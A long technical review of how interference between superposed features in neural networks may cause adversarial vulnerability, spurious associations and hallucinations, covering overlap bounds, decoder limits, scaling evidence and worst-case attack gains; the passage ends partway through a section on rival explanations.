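# Interference between superposed features as a cause of model errors and adversarial vulnerability

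## Superposition, interference and the errors attributed to them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The length of that list is the layer's dimension, m. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, usually describe this vector in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "contains a dog", with a strength that varies from input to input. Large networks appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. The leading explanation is superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors and some of these directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that a later layer that reads the strength of one feature also picks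 up a little of the features that overlap with it.

Several research groups now attribute three kinds of model error to interference. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its true label, so that the model gets it wrong. In a spurious association, the model treats one property as a sign of another that has no real connection with it. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. Much of the idea's appeal is that one geometrical fact might explain all three.

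### The additive model and the readout

Suppose a layer represents n features. On a given input, feature i has an activation aᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and it has a fixed direction wᵢ, a vector of m numbers with length one. The layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) built its account of superposition on this model. It points out that only the last step is linear. Whether a picture contains a dog is a complicated function of its pixels, but once the network has computed the answer, it adds it to h along a straight line. The assumption that networks store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has decent support from work cited in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features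 in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), which found directions for languages, board-game states and places, and changed a model's output by intervening on such directions. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also lists exceptions, including concepts that spread over several dimensions and quantities that vary along a curve.

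How does a later layer get aⱼ back out of h? The simplest way is to project h onto wⱼ, that is, to take their inner product. Substituting the sum for h gives

wⱼ·h = Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ) = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

because wⱼ·wⱼ = 1. The term aⱼ is what the later layer needs. The remaining sum is the interference, which some authors call crosstalk. Each of its terms multiplies the activation of another feature by the overlap of that feature's direction with wⱼ, so a feature does no harm if it is inactive or if its direction is orthogonal to wⱼ.

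The network can make all its directions orthogonal only if n is no larger than m, because a space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Interference is then zero on every input. When n is larger than m, sparsity limits the interference, since only k of the n features are active on any one input, with k much smaller than n, and inactive features contribute nothing. High-dimensional spaces also have room for a great many almost orthogonal directions, which keeps the remaining terms small.

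This formula assumes that a layer reads feature j along wⱼ, but a trained layer can read it along another direction that has little overlap with the neighbouring features that interfere most. The interference then depends on the overlap between that reading direction and the feature directions, as Shi and colleagues set out. Two networks with the same overlaps among their features can therefore make different errors.

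### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. If the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, any two have an inner product of −½. Elhage and colleagues found this triangular arrangement in small networks they trained on synthetic data.

If the first feature is active with strength 1 and the others are absent, a plain projection correctly gives 1 for the first feature but gives −½ for each of the other two, which should be 0. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. Recovery is then exact whatever the strength of the one active feature, but errors appear when features occur together.

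| True activations | Plain projection | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are equally strong, each halves the other. A strong feature can cancel a weak one completely. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

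In the triangle, all the overlaps are negative, so the ReLU alone removes the interference. When five features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions overlap by about +0.31. One active feature then produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, which the ReLU lets through because it is positive. A negative bias, a constant that the layer subtracts before it applies the ReLU, can remove these false readings. Subtracting 0.31 reduces them to zero, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues observed that their networks compensated by lengthening the feature vectors. A fixed bias still removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one, and it only works while the interference stays below the amount subtracted. Ordinary sparse inputs may meet that condition, but someone who can choose the input has no reason to keep the interference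 that low.

### What counts as superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition as requiring that every feature in the set overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder be able to recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Overlap alone is not enough, because a feature that the network has compressed beyond recovery is lost. Recovery also depends on the type of decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two sparse features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder comes close to perfect recovery as they become rarer. A poor linear readout therefore doesn't show that the network itself has trouble reading the feature.

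Superposition is also easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which is more visible. A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector, and researchers call it polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would rotating the feature directions. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so there is no interference and projection still reads each feature without error. Shi and colleagues also describe small networks with more capacity than they need, in which polysemantic neurons form by chance because of the random starting weights.

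Researchers now dispute how common superposition is in neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. Cammarata blames problems in the model's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons,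 partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors thus treats the harm from interference as a reason to think that training avoids it.

None of this rules out overlap between directions, which the readout formula requires. In at least one place, overlap is unavoidable because there are more directions than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions, chooses its next word or word fragment from more than 128,000 options, each with its own direction. Nobody has such a count for features inside the network, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

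### Overlap from lack of room and overlap from similarity

Feature directions can overlap for two quite different reasons, and the correct interpretation of much of the evidence depends on which reason applies.

One reason feature directions overlap is that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. Overlap causes the least interference between features that seldom occur together, so the direction for a chess opening might overlap with the one for a kitchen appliance. This overlap carries no information about either feature. The superposition hypothesis was meant to describe this kind of overlap, and errors that come from it should look arbitrary to a person.

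The other reason directions overlap is that the features are alike. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers place the direction for "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, and that networks trained from different random starting points arrive at similar patterns. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of text. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. The formula counts this overlap as interference, but on typical text it moves the readout toward the correct value.

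The idea that overlapping representations can be useful is older than the term "superposition". Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, cite an argument by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart that orthogonal representations of related things would prevent a network from generalising from one to the other. Kozlowski and colleagues tested the effects of such overlap in current language models. When they moved the vector for "winter" along the direction from "ugly" to "beautiful", the model also described winter as kinder. Across 28 such scales, these side effects were larger where the directions overlapped more. Human raters associate these qualities too. When the researchers applied a transformation that removes much of the shared variance, the match between the model's word vectors and human ratings fell by about 20%, which suggests that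 at least part of the overlap encoded knowledge.

A classifier whose cat and dog directions overlap may mistake a slightly altered image of a cat for a dog. If the directions overlap because the layer has too few dimensions, a wider layer should fix the mistake. If they overlap because cats look like dogs, that likeness causes the mistake, and a network with a separate dimension for every class might still keep the two directions close. Overlap and error would be correlated in both cases. Errors that link features with nothing in common are better evidence for superposition, and so are experiments that vary the number of dimensions while keeping the data the same.

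Even those experiments don't separate the two reasons perfectly, because a shortage of dimensions can itself lead a network to exploit similarity. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, clusters of related words were clearest when the layer was narrow, weakened as it widened, and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

### Attacks, defences and estimated features

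Experiments on these questions mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find adversarial examples. PGD repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed size limit, PGD reduces it to fit within the limit before taking the next step.

Adversarial training is the usual defence. Developers run such attacks on the model during training and train it to label the attacked inputs correctly, often alongside clean ones. The resulting models resist attacks better, but training takes more compute and accuracy on clean inputs tends to drop.

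When a trained network's features are not known in advance, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for them. An SAE is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large set, using only a few at a time. Researchers treat these directions as estimates of the layer's features, but the estimates need to be interpreted with care. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

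### Three claims of rising strength

"Interference causes errors" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that interference *can* cause errors. A single controlled case is enough to establish it, and the table above gives a theoretical one. Stevinson and colleagues make this claim about adversarial examples. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to produce them, but they don't show that it is necessary.

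A stronger claim is that interference causes some of the errors of deployed models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute to interference the failures of language models to combine two concepts, such as a fact and the language of the question. They could predict many of these failures from the angle between the concepts' representations. Their measure adds up the sizes of the overlaps, so it does not distinguish concepts that overlap because they are similar from concepts that overlap because the model lacks room to separate them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) attributes to interference the side effects of adjusting a single feature by hand, and *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) attributes to it the loss of abilities in language models during further training. Proving such a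 claim would require changing the interference in a working model, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the errors change too.

The strongest claim is that interference is the main cause. For adversarial examples, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is "the primary cause". They concede that they have no method for controlling superposition in real models, so they could not test whether reducing it makes those models more robust. Even if it did, that would not show how much of the problem has other causes.

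Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial examples when they found that vulnerability rose with superposition in their small synthetic networks. They sketched what a "superposition maximalist" might say about adversarial examples in general, but were "hesitant to speculate" about how far this holds in practice because there were already good explanations that didn't involve superposition. Four years later, Shi and colleagues take much the same position. They report that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has settled how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it.

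## Theory: interference on ordinary inputs

Spurious associations and hallucinations occur on ordinary inputs, so interference can explain them only if it is large enough to cause errors without an attacker searching for the worst case. Whether it is depends on how much the layer's geometry forces features to overlap, how many features are active at once, and how the next layer reads them.

### How much the directions have to overlap

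Suppose a network's feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, its overlap with a second direction is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square is 1/m on average. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√m, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. In 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

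Overlaps much larger than this are rare. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider directions whose m coordinates are each +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Two such directions overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). Since n directions form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is below n²·exp(−mμ²/2). For a fixed μ, n can therefore grow exponentially with m before an overlap that large becomes likely.

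Elhage and colleagues point to a more general version of this fact, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It says that N points can be mapped linearly into a number of dimensions proportional to log N while every distance between them changes by only a small percentage. If the points are the origin and n orthogonal unit vectors, the map barely changes the vectors' lengths or the distances between them, so it barely changes their angles. The n vectors therefore stay nearly orthogonal in a space with far fewer dimensions.

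The number of directions that fit depends heavily on how much overlap one accepts. In 4,096 dimensions, the bound above guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁶ directions with every overlap below 0.2 (with 99% probability). With a limit of 0.1, it guarantees only about 2,800, fewer than the 4,096 orthogonal directions that already fit. The bound is conservative and the true number is higher, but a modest change in the overlap limit affects it more than a modest change in the width.

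Could a network do better than chance by arranging its directions carefully? As far as the average overlap goes, hardly at all. Put the inner products of all n directions with each other in an n × n table, called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal consists of ones, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are all equal to n/m, which makes it n²/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of the mean square, so

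max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane it is ½, which the triangle attains exactly. For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.0315, while random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0316. Training can therefore barely reduce the average size of the overlaps once n is much larger than m. It can still affect which features overlap, with which sign, and along which direction the next layer reads them.

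With this much overlap, a layer works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues calculate the error of a linear readout when every feature varies on every input, independently and by the same amount. With 100,000 evenly spread directions in 1,000 dimensions, plain projection gives each readout an error variance 99 times the variance of the feature itself. The best linear readout reduces that error variance by a factor of 100 but still leaves 99% of each feature's variance unexplained.

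### From overlaps to false readings

When only k features are active, each with strength 1, the readout of an inactive feature is a sum of k overlaps. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/m, and for random directions the variances add, so the interference has variance k/m and standard deviation √(k/m). The readout of an active feature is 1 plus interference from the other k − 1 active features, so its spread is almost the same.

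In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derived the exact distribution for a slightly different model, in which the direction vectors are normally distributed and their lengths vary a little around one. Given the length of the activation vector h, the readouts of the inactive features are independent normal variables with standard deviation |h|/√m, and |h| is close to √k.

Take n = 100,000 features, of which k = 20 are active, and let the next layer treat a feature as present if its readout exceeds 0.5. The normal distribution then gives the expected number of mistakes per input:

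| Dimensions m | Standard deviation of interference | Inactive features read as active | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 620 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 0.0001 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.00000008 | under 0.0001 |

At m = 1,000, the layer detects practically all of the 20 active features but also about 20 absent ones, so about half of its detections are false readings. At m = 4,000, close to the width of Llama 3 8B, it makes a false reading about once in 13 million inputs. The error rate drops this sharply because the probability of a false reading falls roughly as exp(−m/8k). False readings become rare once m is well above 8k·ln n, which is about 1,800 here.

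Doubling the number of active features doubles this width, but a tenfold increase in the number of stored features adds only about 370 dimensions. Features per dimension, n/m, therefore doesn't reliably measure how error-prone a layer is. A layer with a million features in 4,000 dimensions has 250 features per dimension and makes almost no false readings when 20 features are active. The layer with 1,000 dimensions in the table has only 100 features per dimension and makes 20 false readings.

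False positives far outnumber misses because there are 5,000 times as many inactive features as active ones, so a higher threshold is better. At m = 1,000, raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces false positives from 20 to about 0.2 per input but causes about 0.1 missed features. A trained layer can learn its threshold through the bias, so the 20 false positives partly result from setting the threshold halfway.

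Layers also have to combine features, which is harder than reading them one by one. To detect that A and B are both present, a layer can add the two readouts and apply a threshold between 1 and 2. The sum has twice the variance of a single readout. Li and colleagues studied the width m needed to evaluate all such pairs when k is very small compared with n. With the threshold at 1.5, the average number of errors goes to zero once m exceeds about 16k·ln n, and with the best threshold once it exceeds about 4k·ln n. Getting every output right on nearly every input takes half the width in each case. The average requires more width because errors come in bunches, since an inactive feature that happens to read too high can cause an error in every pair it forms with an active one. A layer just above the lower width would usually make no errors but occasionally make a great many.

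### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes random directions, independent features and equal strengths. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, tested the normal approximation in simulations under similar assumptions, with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 stored features and 64 to 512 dimensions. The measured failure rate converged on the predicted rate as failures became rare. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but trained networks may not meet the assumptions.

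Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. Features tend to be active in groups. A recipe activates many features related to food, and a contract activates many related to law. The standard deviation of √(k/m) relies on positive and negative overlaps cancelling. If 20 active features all overlapped positively with the same inactive feature, by the typical amount of about 0.03 at m = 1,000, its readout would be 0.63, which is above the threshold. Training might prevent such arrangements, or it might make the overlap helpful, as with "December" and "Christmas".

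Random feature directions are fixed once training ends, so the same combination of features produces the same false reading every time it occurs. To a user this would look like a spurious association, because one set of properties would reliably make the model act as if an unrelated property were present.

Interference causes more false readings when features have unequal strengths. Its variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by m, so one feature of strength 10 interferes as much as 100 features of strength 1. If one of the 20 active features has strength 10, the number of false readings in the layer with 4,000 dimensions rises from practically zero to about 190. Rescaling activation vectors to a standard length between layers, as language models do, doesn't help because, as Vompa notes, it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

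The number of active features also varies from one input to the next. With 80 active features, the 4,000-dimensional layer has the same interference as the 1,000-dimensional layer with 20, and again produces about 20 false readings. If this model is right, natural errors from interference should be concentrated on inputs with unusually many active features or one very strong feature, which can be tested.

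Even then, a false reading can cause an error in the model's answer only if the answer depends on that feature, and later layers may filter the reading out.

### Better decoders

So far the next layer has projected h onto each feature direction and applied a threshold. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, offers stronger methods for the same problem, which is to recover a long list of mostly zero numbers from a shorter list of measurements. One of them, basis pursuit, considers every list of activations that would produce exactly h and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries, and it needs only

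m = O(k log(n/k))

dimensions, where O means "at most a constant times".

Garg and colleagues asked how much wider the layer must be if the decoder is a single linear map, with one reading direction per feature. They required every readout to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that

m = O(k² log n) is enough, and m = Ω((k²/log k)·log(n/k)) is necessary

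where Ω means "at least a constant times" and both constants depend on ε. The lower bound holds if ε is larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√n. The width has to grow almost with the square of k, whereas for basis pursuit it grows in proportion to k.

For the upper bound, suppose every overlap is below ε/k. Then the total error from k active features is below ε, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps this small once m is of order k² log n/ε².

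The lower bound must hold for every choice of feature directions and reading directions. Garg and colleagues start from a known result that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. The matrix of overlaps between reading directions and feature directions has rank at most m. If m is too small, every large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that some feature has this much interference with at least 2k others. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, and an input that activates those k produces an error larger than ε.

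Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this lower bound. For features that are either on or off, and k below √n, Garg and colleagues prove that it holds for any increasing activation function, because such a function never changes which of two readouts is larger.

How much does the gap matter on ordinary inputs? For the example with 100,000 features, 20 of them active, and ε = 0.5, the construction behind the upper bound takes about 88,000 dimensions. At that point the network might as well give each feature its own. Vompa asks for less. The set of active features is fixed, the directions are random, and all readouts must be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is then enough that

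m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

This is linear in k and comes to about 2,700 dimensions for δ = 1%. The quadratic requirement therefore comes from ruling out every bad input, including ones that would almost never occur unless someone searched for them. This requirement is weak evidence that networks make interference errors in normal use. On a typical input, the main advantage of basis pursuit over projection is that it recovers the strengths exactly, while projection leaves an error of about √(k/m) in each.

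A single layer of a network cannot run basis pursuit, but several layers might do something similar. They could read all the features, keep the strongest, subtract their contribution from h and read again. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative decoders, but training may not produce one.

A layer can have a lot of overlap between feature directions but very little interference, so measuring only the overlap can be misleading. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the feature directions are all nearly parallel, and so are the reading directions, yet every readout is accurate because each reading direction is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. The construction requires long vectors and fails if all of them have a length close to one.

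### Why noise makes overlap matter again

Exact recovery assumes that h contains only the k active features. Real activation vectors also contain rounding errors, mistakes from earlier layers and whatever the additive model leaves out.

If the directions of two features have overlap ρ, a decoder can remove the interference between them completely by reading the first feature along a direction orthogonal to the second. But that direction captures only part of the first feature, so the decoder has to amplify the result to recover the right strength. The shortest reading vector that works has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), and random noise in h grows by that factor, which is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. So as long as the two directions differ, their overlap limits how well a decoder can separate the features only when h is noisy.

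Plain projection doesn't amplify noise in this way, but noise and interference still share the same margin. Vompa describes this as borrowing from a shared budget, because their variances add. In the table's 2,000-dimensional layer, interference has a standard deviation of 0.10 and causes 0.03 false readings per input. Noise of the same size would also cause 0.03 by itself. Together they have a standard deviation of 0.14 and cause about 20. A layer whose interference alone causes few false readings may therefore have very little margin left for anything else.

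Noise also reduces the advantage of sophisticated decoders. *Model Selection* (2009) analyses one-step thresholding, the project-and-threshold readout of the worked example. The method's guarantees depend on the largest overlap and on a direction's average signed overlap with all the others, in which positive and negative overlaps can cancel. When the signal is weak compared with the noise, one-step thresholding is asymptotically optimal for directions whose largest overlap is of order 1/√m and whose average overlap is of order 1/m.

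### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways overlapping features A and B can cause problems. In alternating interference, only A is present, and the layer has to treat B as absent even though B's readout is slightly raised. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the layer has to distinguish this from, for example, A being present at twice its normal strength.

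Alternating interference is much easier to handle than simultaneous interference, because a threshold can separate a high readout from a low one. With simultaneous interference, the layer must treat a medium readout like a high one but not like a low one, which common activation functions do badly. This is why the triangle of three features works when one feature is active but not when two are.

Alternating interference is also much more frequent than simultaneous interference when features are rare. If each of two features is independently active with probability p, exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p) and both are active with probability p². Alternating interference is therefore about 200 times as frequent at p = 0.01 and about 2,000 times as frequent at p = 0.001. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so as features become rarer, the harm from simultaneous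 interference vanishes relative to the benefit, but the harm from alternating interference does not. Elhage and colleagues' small networks used more superposition as features became rarer. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether a network uses superposition.

Features that exclude each other are ideal candidates for superposition because they never interfere simultaneously. For instance, only one two-word phrase can end at a given position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia language models for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security". These neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron. Adding the activations of three neurons from the same layer therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their data. Features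 that vary continuously are less suited to superposition because a weak true signal looks the same as a strong interfering one.

The pairwise picture doesn't fully apply to a layer with 20 active features, because several of them can happen to push up the readout of the same inactive feature. This causes the false readings in the worked example. One active feature alone would give the others readouts of only about 0.03 at m = 1,000, far below the threshold. Nearly all the false readings concern absent features, so they look like alternating interference, which the pairwise picture treats as harmless. Rarity protects a layer from them only to the extent that it keeps the total number of active features low.

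### Interference and the loss of language models

Training can produce superposition despite these errors because leaving a feature out also causes errors, on every input where the feature would have been useful. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) compares the two kinds of error for equally common, independent features that are each rarely active. When a layer has one feature per dimension, representing a few more reduces the loss by much more than the added crosstalk increases it. Avoiding superposition altogether is therefore never optimal in that model.

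Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that the remaining crosstalk partly explains why loss falls predictably as language models grow. They trained small networks to reconstruct up to 10,240 sparse features from 8 to 1,024 dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With little superposition, the loss came from features the network left out, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features and the loss came from their overlaps. The loss then fell with width m roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, and it was proportional to the average number of active features. Both results match a squared error of k/m. The rule did not hold when a few features were much more common than the rest.

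The researchers then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between the rows was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that their theory predicts.

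The first of these findings is less informative than it looks, because a network that had learned nothing about arranging its directions would pass the same test. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, where m is the width, and the Welch bound rules out anything much smaller when the vocabulary is far larger than the width. The measurement does still exclude larger overlaps.

The exponent is more interesting, but it has other possible explanations. In these model families, depth increases with width, and Liu and colleagues did not model the loss from the intermediate layers. They suggest that this loss shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without interference, because many noisy components do the same task and their outputs are averaged. That theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.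 Shi and colleagues warn that the match does not establish what causes the loss throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

If Liu and colleagues are right, interference contributes a little to every language model's prediction errors on ordinary text, and halving that contribution requires doubling the model's width. But the loss is an average over all predictions, so we cannot tell from it whether these errors include false statements or spurious associations. Liu and colleagues found that stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width in their small networks, and they recommend encouraging superposition rather than reducing it.

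## Theory: interference under attack, and rival explanations

On ordinary inputs, interference stays small mainly because few features are active at once. An attacker can change many features at once, raising those that overlap positively with a target feature and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each change can be tiny because their effects add up to a false reading of the target.

### The worst case for one readout

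Suppose an attacker may change the activation of every feature i by some amount δᵢ, as long as the list of changes, treated as a vector, has length at most ε. The readout of the target feature j then changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ) ≤ ε·√(Σᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The attacker achieves the largest shift by changing each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. For random directions, each squared overlap averages 1/m, so the squared overlaps sum to about n/m and the largest shift is about ε√(n/m), where √(n/m) is the attacker's gain.

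With 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the gain is 5, so a change of length 0.1 shifts the target's readout by 0.5. That is enough to cross the threshold in the earlier example, and the attacker needs to change a typical feature by only about 0.0003. If the directions were orthogonal, the most effective change of the same length would raise the target itself by 0.1.

On an ordinary input to this layer, 20 active features of strength 1 form an activation list of length 4.5 and cause interference with a standard deviation of 0.07. The attack is 1/45 as long and has seven times the effect. Per unit of length, it therefore causes about 316 times as much interference, a factor of √n, because its changes are chosen rather than left to chance.

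A better arrangement of the directions can't remove this gain. The derivation of the Welch bound showed that the squares of all the overlaps add up to at least n²/m, so the sum in the formula, averaged over targets, is at least n/m. Training can bring some features below that average only by leaving others above it. If the directions are evenly spread, changing the reading direction doesn't help either. The gain is then √(n/m) times the length of the reading vector, which must be at least one for the layer to read the target at full strength. The number of features per dimension therefore determines the worst case, even though it was a poor guide to errors on ordinary inputs.

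The attack is weaker if activations can't be negative. Nearly all features are inactive on any one input, so the attacker can then only raise them, and only the half with helpful overlaps are useful. The gain falls to √(n/2m), or about 3.5, and a change of length 0.1 shifts the readout by 0.35. Limiting the sum of the changes' absolute values, instead of their combined length, weakens the attack even more. The 100,000 changes have a combined length of only 0.1, but their absolute values add up to about 25. Under a limit on that sum, the best attack would put the whole budget into the target feature, since no overlap is larger than 1, and superposition would give no gain.

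Gorton and Lewis write that an attacker can make the interference "arbitrarily large" by choosing suitable changes within the budget. But for a fixed budget of this kind, the formula gives an upper limit on the interference, and doubling the gain requires four times as many features per dimension.

### What a real attacker can change

The attack in the example moves the layer's activation vector h by about 0.5 along the target's direction. Any step of that length in that direction raises the readout by 0.5, however many other features share the layer. An attacker with a limit on the change to h would therefore gain nothing from overlap. Overlap helps the attacker earlier, in the map from features to h, where many tiny feature changes with a combined length of 0.1 move h by 0.5.

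The argument thus assumes that the attacker's budget applies to feature activations. This is true of small synthetic networks that receive the features directly as input. An attacker of an image classifier has a budget for changes to pixels, and earlier layers compute the features from those pixels. Those layers determine how far a given pixel change moves h toward the target, and the change could move h far even in a network without superposition. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the formula that Stevinson and colleagues derived for the best attack on a linear classifier. The formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

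A real attacker also can't set every feature freely. If the attacker can adjust only a random set of s features in a layer with m dimensions, the gain falls to √(s/m), so overlap amplifies the attack only if s is greater than m. With 1,000 adjustable features in 4,000 dimensions, the gain is 0.5, and the attacker would do better to change the target directly.

Small images may not allow that. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so small changes to it can vary in at most 3,072 independent ways. If these bear no special relation to the target's overlaps, the gain in the example is about 0.9. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so this limit is much looser. But a network usually computes features with thresholds, and a feature far below its threshold stays at zero when the pixels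 change slightly. In text, the attacker has to replace whole words or word fragments. Each replacement changes many features by large amounts, which makes it hard to make 100,000 adjustments of the right size.

### From one layer to many

Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage compounds with depth. The attack creates false activations in one layer, which feed into the next and cause more interference through a new set of overlaps. If three layers each multiplied the error by 5, it would grow 125-fold.

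The gains multiply like this only if the false activations from one layer form the right pattern for attacking the next, and in the example they don't. The attack raises the target's readout by 0.5, but it changes every other readout by only 0.5 times that feature's overlap with the target, typically 0.008. A threshold that removes ordinary interference also removes these changes. The next layer then receives one false feature instead of the detailed pattern across many features needed to exploit that layer's overlaps.

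An attacker might get around this by targeting many features at once, especially those already close to their thresholds. PGD follows the gradient through the whole network, so it could find such combinations if they exist. Gorton and Lewis argue for compounding but do not prove how large the total effect must be. Deep networks without superposition can also amplify a small change at every layer.

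### Small changes that add up without superposition

One rival explanation uses almost the same mathematics. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a model that multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the best attack changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the sum by εqd, where q is the average size of the weights, so the total shift grows with d even though the limit on each input stays the same. Random noise has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

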